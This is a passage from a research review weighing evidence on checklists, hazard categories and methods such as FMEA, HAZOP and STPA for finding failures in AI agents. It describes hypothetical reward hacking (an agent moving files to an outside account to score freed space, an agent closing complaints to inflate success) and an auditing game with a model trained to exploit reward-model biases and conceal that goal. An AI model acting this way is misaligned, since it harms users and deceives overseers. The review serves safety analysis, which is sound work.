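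This experiment can't show whether a checklist makes people miss other defects, because both flaws were on both lists and the researchers had tried to remove all other problems from the code. For the same reason, it can't show whether asking people to concentrate on security makes them worse at noticing errors of other kinds, such as calculation errors.

Earlier findings on checklists in code inspection are mixed. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, found no significant benefit from checklists in inspections by professional engineers. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, but they also cite several studies that found no significant difference.

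### When the right answer is missing

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that comes much closer to testing the critics' claim, because the researchers deliberately left some correct diagnoses off a checklist. They asked 90 medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group gave only a final diagnosis for each patient. Another also wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. A third did the same with a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for only three of the six patients. The researchers warned these students that the checklist might not include the correct diagnosis.

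Half the students with a checklist got one that covered the first three patients, and the other half got one that covered the last three, so differences between the patients can't explain the results.

| | Final diagnosis only | Own list | Checklist with the answer | Checklist without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Correct diagnosis among those considered | not recorded | 69% | 89% | 66% |
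| Average confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |

The checklist helped a lot when it contained the answer. When it didn't, accuracy was six percentage points lower than with no list, though the difference was not statistically significant. After Kämmer and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty, the estimated loss was three points, with a plausible range from a 15-point loss to a 9-point gain. The experiment doesn't establish that an incomplete checklist does harm, but a moderate loss remains possible.

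Students whose checklist omitted the correct diagnosis considered it about as often as students who wrote their own lists without a checklist. This counts against the idea that a list keeps people from thinking of possibilities that aren't on it. But the checklist raised confidence by about ten points whether or not it included the correct diagnosis. Students with an incomplete checklist were therefore more confident but no more accurate, much as people with a pruned fault tree thought it covered nearly everything. Writing down possibilities may explain some of the increase, since confidence was also somewhat higher among students who wrote their own lists.

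The figures also allow a rough estimate of how complete a checklist must be to help. If it contains the correct answer for a share *f* of patients, expected accuracy is 0.75*f* + 0.43(1 − *f*). This exceeds the 0.49 without a list when *f* is above 0.06/0.32, or about 19 percent. A good list of known AI hazards might easily pass that threshold. For novel failures, however, *f* is zero by definition, so the checklist could at best make no difference.

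An incomplete checklist could be more harmful for finding hazards than for diagnosis. Each patient had one correct diagnosis, so a student who found nothing suitable on the checklist had a reason to keep thinking. An AI agent has many hazards, so a team that finds ten of them on its checklist may feel it has finished, even if the checklist omits an eleventh.

Checklists can also make people stricter about what they accept. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* examined therapists diagnosing mental disorders from written cases. The results suggest checklists could help therapists avoid diagnosing disorders that patients don't have, but could lead them to miss more real ones. Therapists with checklists were again more confident. In a hazard workshop, the corresponding mistake would be to dismiss a real problem because it doesn't quite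 match its description on the list.

### Longer lists and the decisions that follow

Finding more hazards matters only if the organisation then handles them better. In *The influence of checklists and roles on software practitioner risk perception* (Keil, Li and colleagues, 2008), a checklist of project risks helped software practitioners identify more risks. But the number of risks participants identified did not significantly correlate with their decisions, according to a summary in *The Impact of Risk Checklists on Project Manager's Risk Perception* (Li, 2013).

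Li suggests that managers give some risks much more weight than others. Managers may have been right not to change their decisions if the checklist mainly added minor risks, but they should have reacted if it added serious ones. A count of risks doesn't show which kind the checklist added, or what happened to risks outside it.

Identifying more risks can even make people feel safer. Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* describes four experiments in which one group listed a few risks and another spent more effort listing them. In the first three, software developers then estimated how many hours they would need to build a small system and how likely the project was to succeed. In the fourth, project managers judged whether next year's conference would be a success. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the group that did less risk identification.

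| Participants | Average number of risks | Median estimate in hours | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers in Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 | 80% / 80% |
| 49 developers in Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 | 80% / 85% |
| 50 developers in Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 | 70% / 80% |
| 29 project managers in Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | none | 55% / 70% |

In Jørgensen's Polish experiment, four companies had already built almost the same system, taking a median of about 700 hours. Both groups' estimates were far too optimistic, and the developers who had listed more risks were further off.

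The results are weak individually but more persuasive together. Only the difference in confidence among the Polish developers reached the usual 5 percent threshold, and it barely did. Stouffer's method, a standard way to combine results from separate experiments, gives a probability of about 2 percent that chance alone would produce differences in confidence this consistent, and about 6 percent for the estimates in hours.

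Jørgensen offers several explanations. People usually start with the most important risks, so the last one they think of tends to be minor, and it may dominate their impression of the project. In the Polish experiment, 15 of the 25 developers with longer lists rated their first risk as severe, but only three rated their last one as severe. People may also find it hard to think of another risk and conclude that few remain, as some did when researchers asked for more causes of failure in the fault tree experiments. Jørgensen cites Sanna and Schwarz (2004), who similarly found that students asked for 12 ways to fail an exam predicted better results than students asked for three.

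Listing risks may also make people feel more in control. In Vietnam, 79 percent of the developers who did more risk identification rated their competence for the project as good or very good, compared with 60 percent of the others. The other two groups of developers showed smaller differences in the same direction. But in Vietnam and Poland, the developers with longer lists had also thought back over similar projects, which might have made them feel more competent regardless of how many risks they listed. None of the experiments could separate these explanations.

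Jørgensen chose simple projects so that more searching would be unlikely to uncover anything important. The developers worked quickly and gave their estimates straight after listing the risks. The findings therefore apply best to sessions in which people pad the list with minor items, and they give no reason to think that discovering a serious hazard would reassure anyone. Jørgensen also didn't score the lists against a complete set of risks, so the findings don't show how a checklist affects the search for risks that aren't on it.

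Jørgensen suggests estimating the work first as if nothing will go wrong, then adding the expected effect of each risk and an allowance for unidentified risks. With this method, a longer list of risks can only raise the estimate. He had not yet tested it. An AI developer could adapt it by having reviewers assess each hazard separately and add an allowance for the residual branch. Asking everyone at the end of a long session how safe the system feels would risk the bias he describes.

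### Construction crews and sources of energy

The strongest evidence for prompts comes from building sites. Albert, Hallowell and colleagues taught construction crews to search for hazards by thinking about ten sources of energy: gravity, motion, mechanical, electrical, pressure, temperature, chemical, biological, radiation and sound. The idea is that every physical injury involves the release of some kind of energy. A worker who thinks about gravity, for example, might notice a loose tool on a scaffold.

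The Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition* (2013) reports trials with 18 crews at six industrial sites. Each crew used the energy categories with one of three tools: a guide for judging and improving the safety meeting before each job, a computer game set on a virtual building site, or a magnetic board on which workers displayed the hazards they expected.

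The researchers scored each crew by dividing the number of hazards it identified by the number it encountered. Two safety managers and a researcher watched each four-hour work period and recorded the hazards. At each site, the three crews began using their tool at different times. If one crew improved as soon as it started and the others didn't, a change in the weather or site management was unlikely to be the cause.

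All 18 crews improved. They identified between 29 and 57 percent of hazards before the trials and between 53 and 83 percent afterwards, and the average rose from 45 to 71 percent. The crews also found more hazards in photographs of other building sites.

These results are harder to attribute to attention alone than those of the code review experiment, because the crews were already holding safety meetings before the trials. But besides the ten words, the crews got feedback, goals, practice or a visible record of what they had found, depending on the tool. No crew got these extras without the energy categories, so the trials can't show how much the categories contributed. The Construction Industry Institute advises against turning the meeting guide into a checklist, because the guide's detailed descriptions and the process of assessing a meeting were among its main benefits. The observers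 probably also knew which crews had started using the tools, which could have influenced their counts.

Workers tend to overlook particular kinds of hazard, which is one reason to think the categories mattered. Kuehner-Hebert, a journalist who has written about Hallowell's research, reports that people easily notice hazards involving gravity and motion but often miss mechanical, pressure and chemical ones. Reminders of the neglected categories would direct people's attention to the hazards they tend to miss.

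The observers recorded all the hazards they saw, so crews could get credit for hazards that no document listed. This is a better test than one that scores only checklist items. It still provides little evidence about omitted categories, because the ten energy sources were meant to cover every physical hazard on the site.

AI reviewers usually have to imagine hazards in a system that is not yet in use, whereas a construction crew can look around the site. In *Measuring and improving designer hazard recognition skill*, Hallowell and Hansen (2016) studied a task closer to that of AI reviewers, asking designers to find construction hazards in design documents. The designers identified 38 percent of the hazards, and the energy categories improved their performance by 27 percent. About a quarter of construction hazards could not be identified at the design stage. AI developers probably face a similar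 limit, since some hazards may depend on how customers or staff later use the system.

### Specific items and general categories

The construction results seem to conflict with those from code review, where even a tailored checklist added nothing. The form of the prompt may partly explain the difference. Unlike a checklist item, a category such as pressure can lead a worker to a hazard that whoever wrote the categories never considered.

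Short sets of categories are also easier to remember and use throughout a job, but they don't always help people search more completely. In Bond and colleagues' experiment, headings led MBA students to write longer lists without reducing the number of objectives they missed. The construction crews had an advantage over those students because they had practised with the categories and the hazards were often physically in front of them.

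A general category can also be too abstract to suggest anything. *Judgment and Decision Making in Managing IT Project Risks* reports that IT project managers who thought concretely identified more risks than those who thought abstractly. A workshop leader could give a team a broad category and ask it to trace one particular task. For "changes to records", the team might follow a customer's request to correct an address and ask what the agent could alter by mistake.

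The main difficulty in adapting the energy categories to AI is finding a set that covers enough of the possible hazards. Safety engineers have a reason from physics to believe that ten sources of energy account for nearly all physical injuries, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of misalignment. For example, a hypothetical team might organise its search by what an agent can do: read data, change records, spend money, send messages and start other agents. The team would probably find data leaks, deletions and improper refunds. It might miss the risk that staff stop checking the agent's work, because that hazard comes from what people do rather than what the agent does.

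### Threat catalogues for novices and experts

Security analysts often use much larger aids, catalogues that list known threats and the measures against them. In *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls* (2015), De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues tested such catalogues with 15 professionals in air traffic management. People without security expertise who used a risk assessment method with a catalogue identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts who used the method without one.

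This suggests that a catalogue can give people some of the knowledge they would otherwise need from an expert. It could similarly help a hospital administrator or customer-service manager who reviews an agent for an AI developer, and who knows the setting but may never have heard of specification gaming. However, the experiment had no group of non-experts working without a catalogue, so the method itself may have produced much of the result. With so few participants, a real difference in quality between the groups could also have gone undetected. A measure of quality also doesn't show whether either group missed threats outside the catalogue.

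Tailoring a catalogue to a field may not improve the assessments made with it. In *Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?*, Labunets, Paci and Massacci compared a specialised catalogue with a general one in an experiment with 18 master's students. They found no difference in how well the students carried out the assessment, although those with the specialised catalogue found it more useful and easier to use. This was another small experiment, but it gives a developer some reason to try an existing general catalogue before paying for a new specialised one.

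Experts have less to gain from reminders of things they already know, and may not even read them. In a study of how auditors decide when to stop looking for risks, White found that participants generally ignored an available checklist. They preferred to build a mental picture of the client's business and stop once it seemed complete, and those who did so performed better. The engineers who built an AI agent may work the same way, relying on their understanding of how its parts fit together. A trial that gives them a checklist should record whether they used it, because otherwise a finding of no effect could mean either that the checklist was useless or that nobody opened it.

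## The record of systematic safety reviews in engineering

Safety engineers often start from a description of the system instead of a list of known hazards. They go through its parts, steps or commands in order and ask the same few questions about each. In principle, this lets them find hazards that the author of a checklist never considered. Researchers have tested whether it does by giving separate teams the same system to review and by comparing the hazards they find with accident records.

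### Three methods applied to one agent

Suppose an AI agent clears old files from a company's shared drive. A scanner lists the files nobody has opened for a year, the agent decides which of them the company no longer needs, and a tool deletes those. An employee watches a running total of the space freed and can pause the agent at any time.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team asks how each part of the system could fail and works out the causes and effects. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe it would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to notice, and multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. The table lists examples of hazards that a team might find with FMEA, with HAZOP's guide words and with STPA's questions about each command.

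| Method | What the team examines | Prompt | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The scanner | How could it fail? | It records a wrong date, and the agent deletes a contract still in force |
| HAZOP | Deleting a file | More | The tool deletes the whole folder |
| HAZOP | Deleting a file | Late | Somebody has started using the file again |
| HAZOP | Deleting a file | Reverse | A backup restores personal data the company had to erase |
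| STPA | The command to pause | Withheld | The agent goes on deleting files that people need |
| STPA | The command to pause | Given | The company misses a legal deadline for erasing data |
| STPA | The command to pause | Mistimed | The employee pauses the agent after the files have gone |
| STPA | The command to pause | Stopped too soon | The agent restarts before anyone has found the fault |

An STPA team then asks what could cause each unsafe command. The employee might fail to pause the agent because the running total shows how much space it has freed but not which files it has deleted. The display works as its designers intended, so an FMEA team looking for broken parts could easily miss the problem.

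### How well separate teams agree

Two teams can apply the same method to the same process and list mostly different failures, so the method's questions alone do not determine the results. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two teams at large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Both teams had used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, about 20 percent of the 83 distinct failures they found between them.

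The teams described the process in the same five main steps, so they didn't disagree much about its structure. Their answers apparently depended on what each team knew or happened to think of. The two hospitals may also have worked slightly differently, which could explain some of the difference in their answers.

Shebl and colleagues compared the failures with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports. Applying the HAZOP guide word "no" to the step of giving the drug would have directly prompted a team to consider omitted doses. Reading the incident reports would have done the same, because nearly all of them were older than the analyses.

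The scores were no more dependable than the lists. The two teams ranked the failures differently, and Shebl and colleagues also argue that multiplying the scores is unsound, because a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4 in any measurable sense. A failure that scores 8 for severity, 3 for probability and 8 for detection difficulty gets 192, but so does a much milder failure that scores 3, 8 and 8.

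*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) found that two companies competing for a British defence contract agreed more closely on the hazards by the end of the assessment than they had halfway through. Both worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Halfway through, they had only 22 of 56 distinct hazards in common, excluding those from optional features that the project later dropped. By the end, they had 35 of 46 in common.

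Agreement rose from 39 to 76 percent, but a different auditor matched the hazards each time, so some of the rise could reflect differences in the auditors' judgment. Because the companies used similar sources, closer agreement also doesn't prove that they had fewer hazards left to find. The companies gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 shared hazards, partly because their designs differed.

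Disagreement between analysts is less of a problem if somebody combines their work. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* describes a test of Net-HARMS, a method for finding risks across a whole system of work. Individual participants' results matched an expert analysis poorly, but the combined results of two groups matched it significantly better.

### Hazards that HAZOP teams missed

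Suokas's *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* compared HAZOP studies with independent analyses of the same systems, with other methods and with accident records. According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP in this study found 89 percent of the hazards of the kinds it searches for and 71 percent of the hazards in accident reports. Suokas says HAZOP missed hazards partly because it relies on people's judgment rather than a fixed procedure that would be sure to find everything.

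Safety reviews also miss some kinds of causes more often than others. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) used descriptions of 69 incidents, most of them from Finnish process plants, to judge which contributing causes HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified. They estimated 55 percent overall, with 66 percent for physical causes, 49 percent for human causes and 33 percent for causes in management and information. The true figures may be lower, because they made these judgments after the incidents, when a cause can look more obvious than it was.

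The two lower figures are probably the better guide for AI agents, because whether an agent's mistake causes harm often depends on what staff can see, how they interpret it and who has the authority to intervene.

Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, followed a Danish chemical plant from design to start-up. The team carried out a HAZOP, analysed the errors operators could make, and went through a list of causes drawn from about 2,000 accidents. Together these methods identified nearly all of the roughly 200 hazards visible in the plant's diagrams. Checks of the finished plant then revealed about 20 more that nobody could have found from the diagrams. The count excludes any hazards that emerged after start-up.

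HAZOP on its own did less well. It led to 12 design changes, and a later analysis of operator errors led to another 23. The HAZOP team had worked before the operating procedures were available, so it hadn't considered, for example, a valve still open from an earlier step.

The plant also provides some direct evidence on whether prompts narrow a search. The team underestimated how often product would freeze and block a condenser, a type of heat exchanger. Taylor and colleagues think that solving a different blockage problem had probably distracted the team from this one. They also found that the HAZOP form, which took the team through the plant one vessel or pipe at a time, tended to hide problems with heat exchangers. This explanation came after the fact, but it matches what critics of prompts expect.

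Another printed list seems to have helped. The team had analysed an earlier design with similar equipment, using a form that didn't list common causes. For the equipment that the two designs shared, the team recorded 9 possible disturbances in the earlier design and 19 in the final one, when the form did list causes. Practice on the earlier design could explain part of the increase. But Taylor and colleagues noticed that the list was especially useful towards the end of a long analysis, when people were running out of imagination and patience.

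Many companies combine guide words with lists in this way. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies and found that most had their own checklists of prompts for each guide word. They think some companies' procedures don't adequately cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are often more dangerous than normal operation. They also write that how complete a HAZOP is depends critically on how skilfully the team interprets the guide words. In practice, then, a HAZOP can turn into a checklist exercise, and the consultancy Primatech warns that teams will probably miss important hazards if they pick deviations from a standard set by rote.

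### STPA and the older methods

Leveson developed STPA partly because she considered the older methods too narrow. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that HAZOP and fault trees rely on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete because modern systems depend so much on computers.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on the software for a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision warning system. The students listed safety requirements, which state what the software must do or avoid doing to keep the system safe.

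| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all listed requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of categories covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Average time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA produced the longest lists and the widest range. The shares in the top row add up to 100 percent, so if any two methods led to the same requirement, the researchers must have counted it more than once. The figures therefore compare the lengths of the lists and can't show how much each method missed. STPA also took longer, so although its lists were 36 percent longer than FMEA's, it produced only about 10 percent more requirements per hour of work.

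The measure of range may favour STPA as well, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based their categories partly on Leveson's own classification of what can go wrong in a control system. Each method also had only three group results, so one unusually able or careless group could have changed the averages considerably.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and others applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that a standard aviation safety process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. We would expect such omissions if Leveson's argument is right, though she created STPA and took part in the study. In a more independent test, people applied STPA and two other systems-based methods on two separate occasions. They identified the most risks with STPA, but the results of all three methods were only weakly to moderately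 consistent and accurate. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

Mylius applied STPA to a published argument for the safety of an AI agent and identified human, organisational, operational and technical causes of harm, as well as missing feedback. For example, security staff might lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers resist it. Mylius concludes that unstructured analysis may miss such causes.

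That is plausible, but the exercise can't establish it. One analyst carried it out, and no control group analysed the same system by free listing. The published argument was a sketch, not meant to be exhaustive, so finding omissions in it was not a demanding test. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have led to the same causes.

The exercise was also narrow. Mylius started with the system's boundary, the possible losses and 18 hazards already defined, then concentrated on one of those hazards. The results are therefore evidence that STPA can uncover new causes of a known hazard, which is useful for choosing safeguards. They provide little evidence on whether it helps people identify a hazard that nobody has listed.

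There is some evidence that STPA is worth the effort in a working company. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. According to Google, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the pilot, as Mylius describes it, didn't compare STPA with a method that takes less effort.

### A failure outside the diagram

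Methods that derive questions from a system's structure avoid one limit of a list of past failures, because they let a team ask about combinations of events that have never occurred. An STPA team reviewing the rental cars' anti-theft device would have asked when disabling a car is unsafe, but someone would still have had to think of ferries, which wouldn't have appeared in a diagram of the car.

As a harder test, suppose the company trained the file-clearing agent by rewarding it for every gigabyte it freed. The agent learns to move files to a free storage account outside the company, which frees space without deleting anything but exposes confidential documents. The team's description of the system included neither the training process nor the outside account.

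An FMEA team would have had no part to examine for either failure. A HAZOP team could have used the guide word "other than", which means that something quite different from the intended action happens. That covers the failure, but it gives little more help than "all other problems" gave the students who saw a pruned fault tree. An STPA team would have asked about the commands in its diagram, which did not include moving files.

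The result changes if the STPA team adds the training process to the diagram and treats the reward as a command to the agent. The team would then ask when rewarding freed space could cause harm, and one answer is that the agent might free space in a way nobody wants. To reach that answer, the team needs to know only that training shapes what the agent does, and doesn't have to imagine the outside account first. A broader diagram can therefore lead a team towards a novel failure, but it also limits the search, much as a taxonomy does.

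A complete diagram of an AI agent is harder to draw than one of most machines. Engineers can list nearly everything a valve might do, since it can open, close or stick somewhere in between. The possible actions of an agent that can write and run its own commands don't fit in a short list.

Even the Danish plant's review left a serious hazard unresolved until the final checks. When the team checked the edge of the area it had analysed, it realised that a single fault in the electronic controller could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel and release boiling methanol. An earlier meeting had raised a general version of the problem, but the written instruction was ambiguous and the team had fixed only part of it, so better imagination would not have been enough without better follow-up.

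Taylor and colleagues recommend choosing the boundary by asking, "What hazards are we omitting, and why". An AI developer could put that question to people who didn't draw the diagram, preferably people outside the team. The two hospital teams independently described the same five steps, so a second diagram by similar colleagues might well leave out the same things.

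## Tests of people searching for AI failures

The most direct test of the two claims about prompts would randomly assign some AI safety teams to free listing and others to a checklist, then count what each group finds that isn't on the checklist. No such trial has been found. The closest study is *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), which used ten workshops with 54 people to study how AI could help groups foresee an AI system's effects.

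### Workshops with and without a method

The participants came from universities and companies and worked in groups of four to seven. Six groups considered a companionship chatbot, and four considered a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant.

The chatbot groups used one of three methods. In free-form brainstorming, a group had a blank canvas, which makes the method close to free listing. In the Futures Wheel, a group imagined the chatbot becoming mainstream, asked what would happen next, and repeated the question until it had three rings of consequences. In Empathy Mapping, a group picked two people with a stake in the chatbot, one easy to relate to and one not, and wrote down what each would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. Half the groups also had an AI tool.

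Outside raters then scored each risk. The table gives the chatbot results by method.

| Method | Number of risks | Plausibility (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 67 | 3.72 | 3.34 | 1.79 |
| Futures Wheel, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 3.40 | 1.83 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 3.44 | 1.71 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 1.80 |
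| Empathy Mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 3.61 | 1.90 |

Empathy Mapping scored highest on all three ratings, though its lead on novelty was small. The Futures Wheel produced the most risks (111), but they became less plausible with each ring.

The counts may not be comparable across methods. They add up to 256, but the six main chatbot workshops produced only 176 risks, so the table must include earlier workshops, which may not have been divided equally among the methods. The ratings are safer to compare, but they also come from very few groups. In the main study, each method had only one group with the AI tool and one without it, so a single well-informed group could account for a difference. Govers and colleagues also don't report assigning people to methods at random.

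The results also don't show whether either method widened the range of risks groups found, because the raters judged how imaginative each risk was, not how many kinds of harm a group covered. Both methods direct attention to people and society. An empathy map of a lonely user leads easily to the risk of dependence on the chatbot, but it gives a group no particular reason to ask whether training rewarded the chatbot for keeping that user talking. These methods might do worse than a blank canvas at finding alignment failures, and this study couldn't have detected that.

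### What developers write down and what goes wrong

Another way to look for blind spots is to compare the risks people record with the harms that occur. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 (14 percent) had a section on risks. The template's request for risk details is a prompt of a sort, but developers left it unanswered in 52,983 of those sections.

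Many of the others had copied their answers. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,863 distinct risks from 2,672 cards. To compare developers' concerns with real harms, they used an AI model to sort all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies, and 869 reported incidents into the same seven categories.

| Category | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
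| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos. Its share of incidents was more than five times its share of developers' mentions. Researchers came closer to the incident share, with malicious use making up 17 percent of 967 risks from published frameworks. But only 6 percent of those risks concerned misinformation, less than half its share of incidents.

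Some of this mismatch is reasonable. The developer of a small program that sorts text has no need to warn about faked videos. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18 percent of the risks researchers described but only 4 percent of incidents. Rao and colleagues see that as foresight, because such harm builds up slowly and seldom makes the news. The comparison therefore shows where developers' attention differs from reported harm, but not how many harms developers failed to imagine.

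Existing lists may be better at naming harms than at explaining how they arise. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most incidents arose from how people used the system, and most harmed somebody other than the user. Li and colleagues started with published taxonomies and found only one kind of harm, out of 41 in their final list, that earlier work had not covered. However, their starting list of failures dealt with engineering faults, so they had to add failures that come from use. A team with a similar list could know that fraud is a possible harm but have no prompt to consider how a customer might use its agent to commit it.

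In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result from unprompted complaints. They used an AI model to select 575,000 Reddit posts as being about AI harms and to build a taxonomy from those posts alone. The taxonomy covered the risks that experts had already defined and added finer ones, such as privacy breaches by agents and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. About three in ten of the posts the researchers checked weren't about AI harms. Even so, the study suggests that experts' broad categories hold up fairly well and that the gaps are mostly in the detail.

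That reassurance doesn't extend to alignment failures. In Rao and colleagues' taxonomy, the subcategory for AI pursuing its own goals accounts for less than 1 percent of both developers' mentions and incidents. Their incidents run only to January 2025, when far fewer companies used AI agents. More importantly, incident databases and Reddit posts contain only what somebody noticed. If a customer-service agent closes difficult complaints to improve its success rate, customers may complain about bad service without learning the cause.

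### Tools that suggest possible harms

Researchers have built tools that show people harms they might not think of. Two early ones were AHA! (2023) and Farsight (2024). AHA! described possible harms in short scenarios, while Farsight showed developers news of related incidents and helped them work out who might be affected. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight tools for assessing AI's effects, including these two, and found that all eight served individuals and neglected how teams work together.

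*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2026) also uses scenarios, each describing a bias in a system for diagnosing disease or hiring staff, such as training data that leaves out part of the population. Human participants and a language model then judge which harms could follow. The harms that people linked to a bias varied with the setting. This could help a team that knows about a bias see consequences it had overlooked. But the harms come from an existing taxonomy, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would think of harms outside it. And because every scenario starts with a bias, the method doesn't lead people to failures with other causes.

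The AI tool in Govers and colleagues' workshops was more flexible. It could give hints, suggest risks, group ideas and look up past incidents, but only when the group asked. Chatbot groups with the tool produced 48 percent more entries than those without it, but that figure includes benefits and safeguards. They listed only 20 percent more risks (96 versus 80), and the kidney system groups listed 10 percent more (46 versus 42). The raters found the chatbot risks about equally novel with the tool (1.83) and without it (1.80).

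The tool had a larger effect on how people felt. In the chatbot test, participants who had the tool finished more confident that they could assess the risks (3.80 against 3.03 out of 5), less anxious, and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend or relative (2.74 against 1.97). Some of that confidence may have been justified, since their lists were longer and the risks more plausible. But finding more risks in a product would not normally make someone more willing to recommend it. Jørgensen's software developers were also more optimistic after listing more risks.

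The only randomised comparison among these studies was between two starting lists of risks. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, divided 40 young chatbot users into 11 teams and asked them to build a Futures Wheel for a companion chatbot. Five teams first read risks that AI practitioners had listed in earlier workshops. The other six read the same number of risks from a simulated discussion, in which AI agents played people with a stake in the chatbot, such as a parent or a pharmacist.

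| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | AI-generated list |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| *Selected categories* | | |
| Human–computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

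Teams with the AI-generated list didn't find more immediate consequences than teams with the practitioners' list, but they traced those consequences further. None of the five teams with the practitioners' list named any risk in the category that includes AI pursuing its own goals, though that category also covers ordinary errors and breakdowns. The practitioners' list may have drawn these teams away from such failures, or the AI-generated list may have pointed the other teams towards them. A group with no list would have helped to separate these explanations, but the trial didn't have one, so it also can't show whether either list was better than none. The trial is still good evidence that the content of a starting list affects what people find, though with only 11 teams the exact differences are uncertain.

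Zhou and colleagues also report that their simulated discussion produced more novel risks than simpler ways of using a language model. This result has a serious limitation, because they based the scores on risks that matched one a practitioner had already listed. Of the practitioners' 244 risks, 108 had a match. A hazard that only the AI agents had thought of could not raise the score.

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, compared people with AI agents on the same kind of task. They asked 42 experts and 42 laypeople to build Futures Wheels for four products, including a companion chatbot and an app for arranging an assisted death. Even the people who could ask an AI model for suggestions produced a narrower set of risks than the agents did, with fewer effects on society as a whole. In Govers and colleagues' workshops, by contrast,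 people thought more about society and the long term, while the risks the AI tool produced mostly concerned what the model could do.

Differences in the models' instructions probably explain much of this disagreement. Govers and colleagues' tool asked the model for one specific risk, in under ten words and within one of six categories. Fröhling and colleagues told their agents to follow each consequence through three rounds until it affected society at large. In both studies, the model mostly produced the kind of risk the researchers requested. A model's instructions can therefore narrow a team's list, as a checklist can.

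Running the model again doesn't necessarily help. Fröhling and colleagues ran their agents 30 times for each product, and new risks had largely stopped appearing after about 20 runs. Each run also produced nearly the same mix of categories, with almost nothing about the environment. A team could easily mistake the lack of new risks for a sign that its list was complete, when it had only exhausted one set of instructions.

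### Auditing games

All of these studies asked people to imagine failures. In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a real model and test whether people who haven't been told what it is can find it. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can score the search without relying on anyone's opinion of a list of imagined failures.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in a March 2025 study for Anthropic. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then examined the model's behaviour, internal workings or training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams identified the objective, but relied heavily on samples of the training data to do so. The one team without access to the data did not identify the objective.

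This is encouraging evidence for open-ended search, since the teams found an alignment failure that nobody had described to them. It also suggests that information about a system may matter more than better categories. For example, a team reviewing the invented file-clearing agent would be much more likely to find the problem if it knew what the training rewarded. But a single team's failure in the game is weak evidence, because that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

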